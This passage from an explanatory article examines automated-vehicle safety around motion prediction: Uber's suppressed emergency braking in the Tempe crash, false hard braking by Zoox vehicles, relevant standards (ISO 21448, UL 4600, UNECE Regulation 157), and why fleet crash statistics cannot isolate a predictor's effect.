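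The last safeguard is emergency braking that responds to what the sensors detect now, without waiting for the planner. Uber's system suppressed it for one second out of concern about false alarms, and was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, but the system limited how quickly braking could build up, so the speed would have been about 35 mph. Uber later allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

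Uber's concern had some basis. In April 2024, motorcycles ran into the back of two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unnecessarily hard, one because of a cyclist alongside and the other because the software wrongly predicted a collision. Real emergencies are so rare that even a good detector may raise mostly false alarms. With one emergency every 10,000 kilometres and one false alarm every 1,000, ten of every eleven hard stops would be unnecessary. Braking gently at the first sign of danger and harder as the evidence grows reduces the number of unnecessary hard stops, provided the car starts braking early enough.

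### What standards and rules ask

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Many wrong forecasts fit this description. Developers who follow the standard reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. For Waymo, the towed pickup became a known scenario in December 2023.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The argument must cover prediction, among other functions. A company could use the results of the checks above as evidence, but it would have to justify its own pass marks.

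The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations that many countries adopt. Its Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has a numerical test for a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is more than

v_rel/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second, and if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The rule tests whether the whole car responds in time, so a company can pass with an elaborate predictor or with none. UNECE's broader guidelines for automated driving combine audits, simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after release.

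None of these documents sets a maximum ADE or FDE. Such a limit would do little for safety, because these errors correlate only weakly with driving performance in closed-loop tests. In the United States, the NTSB recommended after the Tempe crash that companies testing automated cars be required to submit safety self-assessments, which were then voluntary, and that NHTSA evaluate them.

### What fleet crash rates can't show

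Comparing crash rates before and after installing a new predictor can require an impractical amount of driving. Suppose wrong forecasts cause one crash in ten and the new predictor prevents all of those crashes. Detecting the 10% drop with 80% probability would take about 2,800 crashes across the two periods. At one crash per million miles, that is about 3 billion miles of driving.

The comparison would still not isolate the predictor's effect. A software release usually changes several things, and Waymo's school-bus fix came with other changes to how its cars behave around school buses. Driving conditions also change as companies enter new cities or, like Waymo in California, lose access to freeways. A poor predictor can go unnoticed if a cautious planner leaves room for its mistakes. Crash rates also miss failures like the school-bus violations, which Waymo says caused no collisions.

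Randomly assigning the old and new predictors to cars in the same areas would remove most of these differences, if nothing else in the software changed. It would not reduce the number of crashes needed to compare them. For a single crash, engineers can rerun the recorded scene with a different forecast and see whether the planner would have braked in time, as long as the change would not have affected how other road users moved up to that point.
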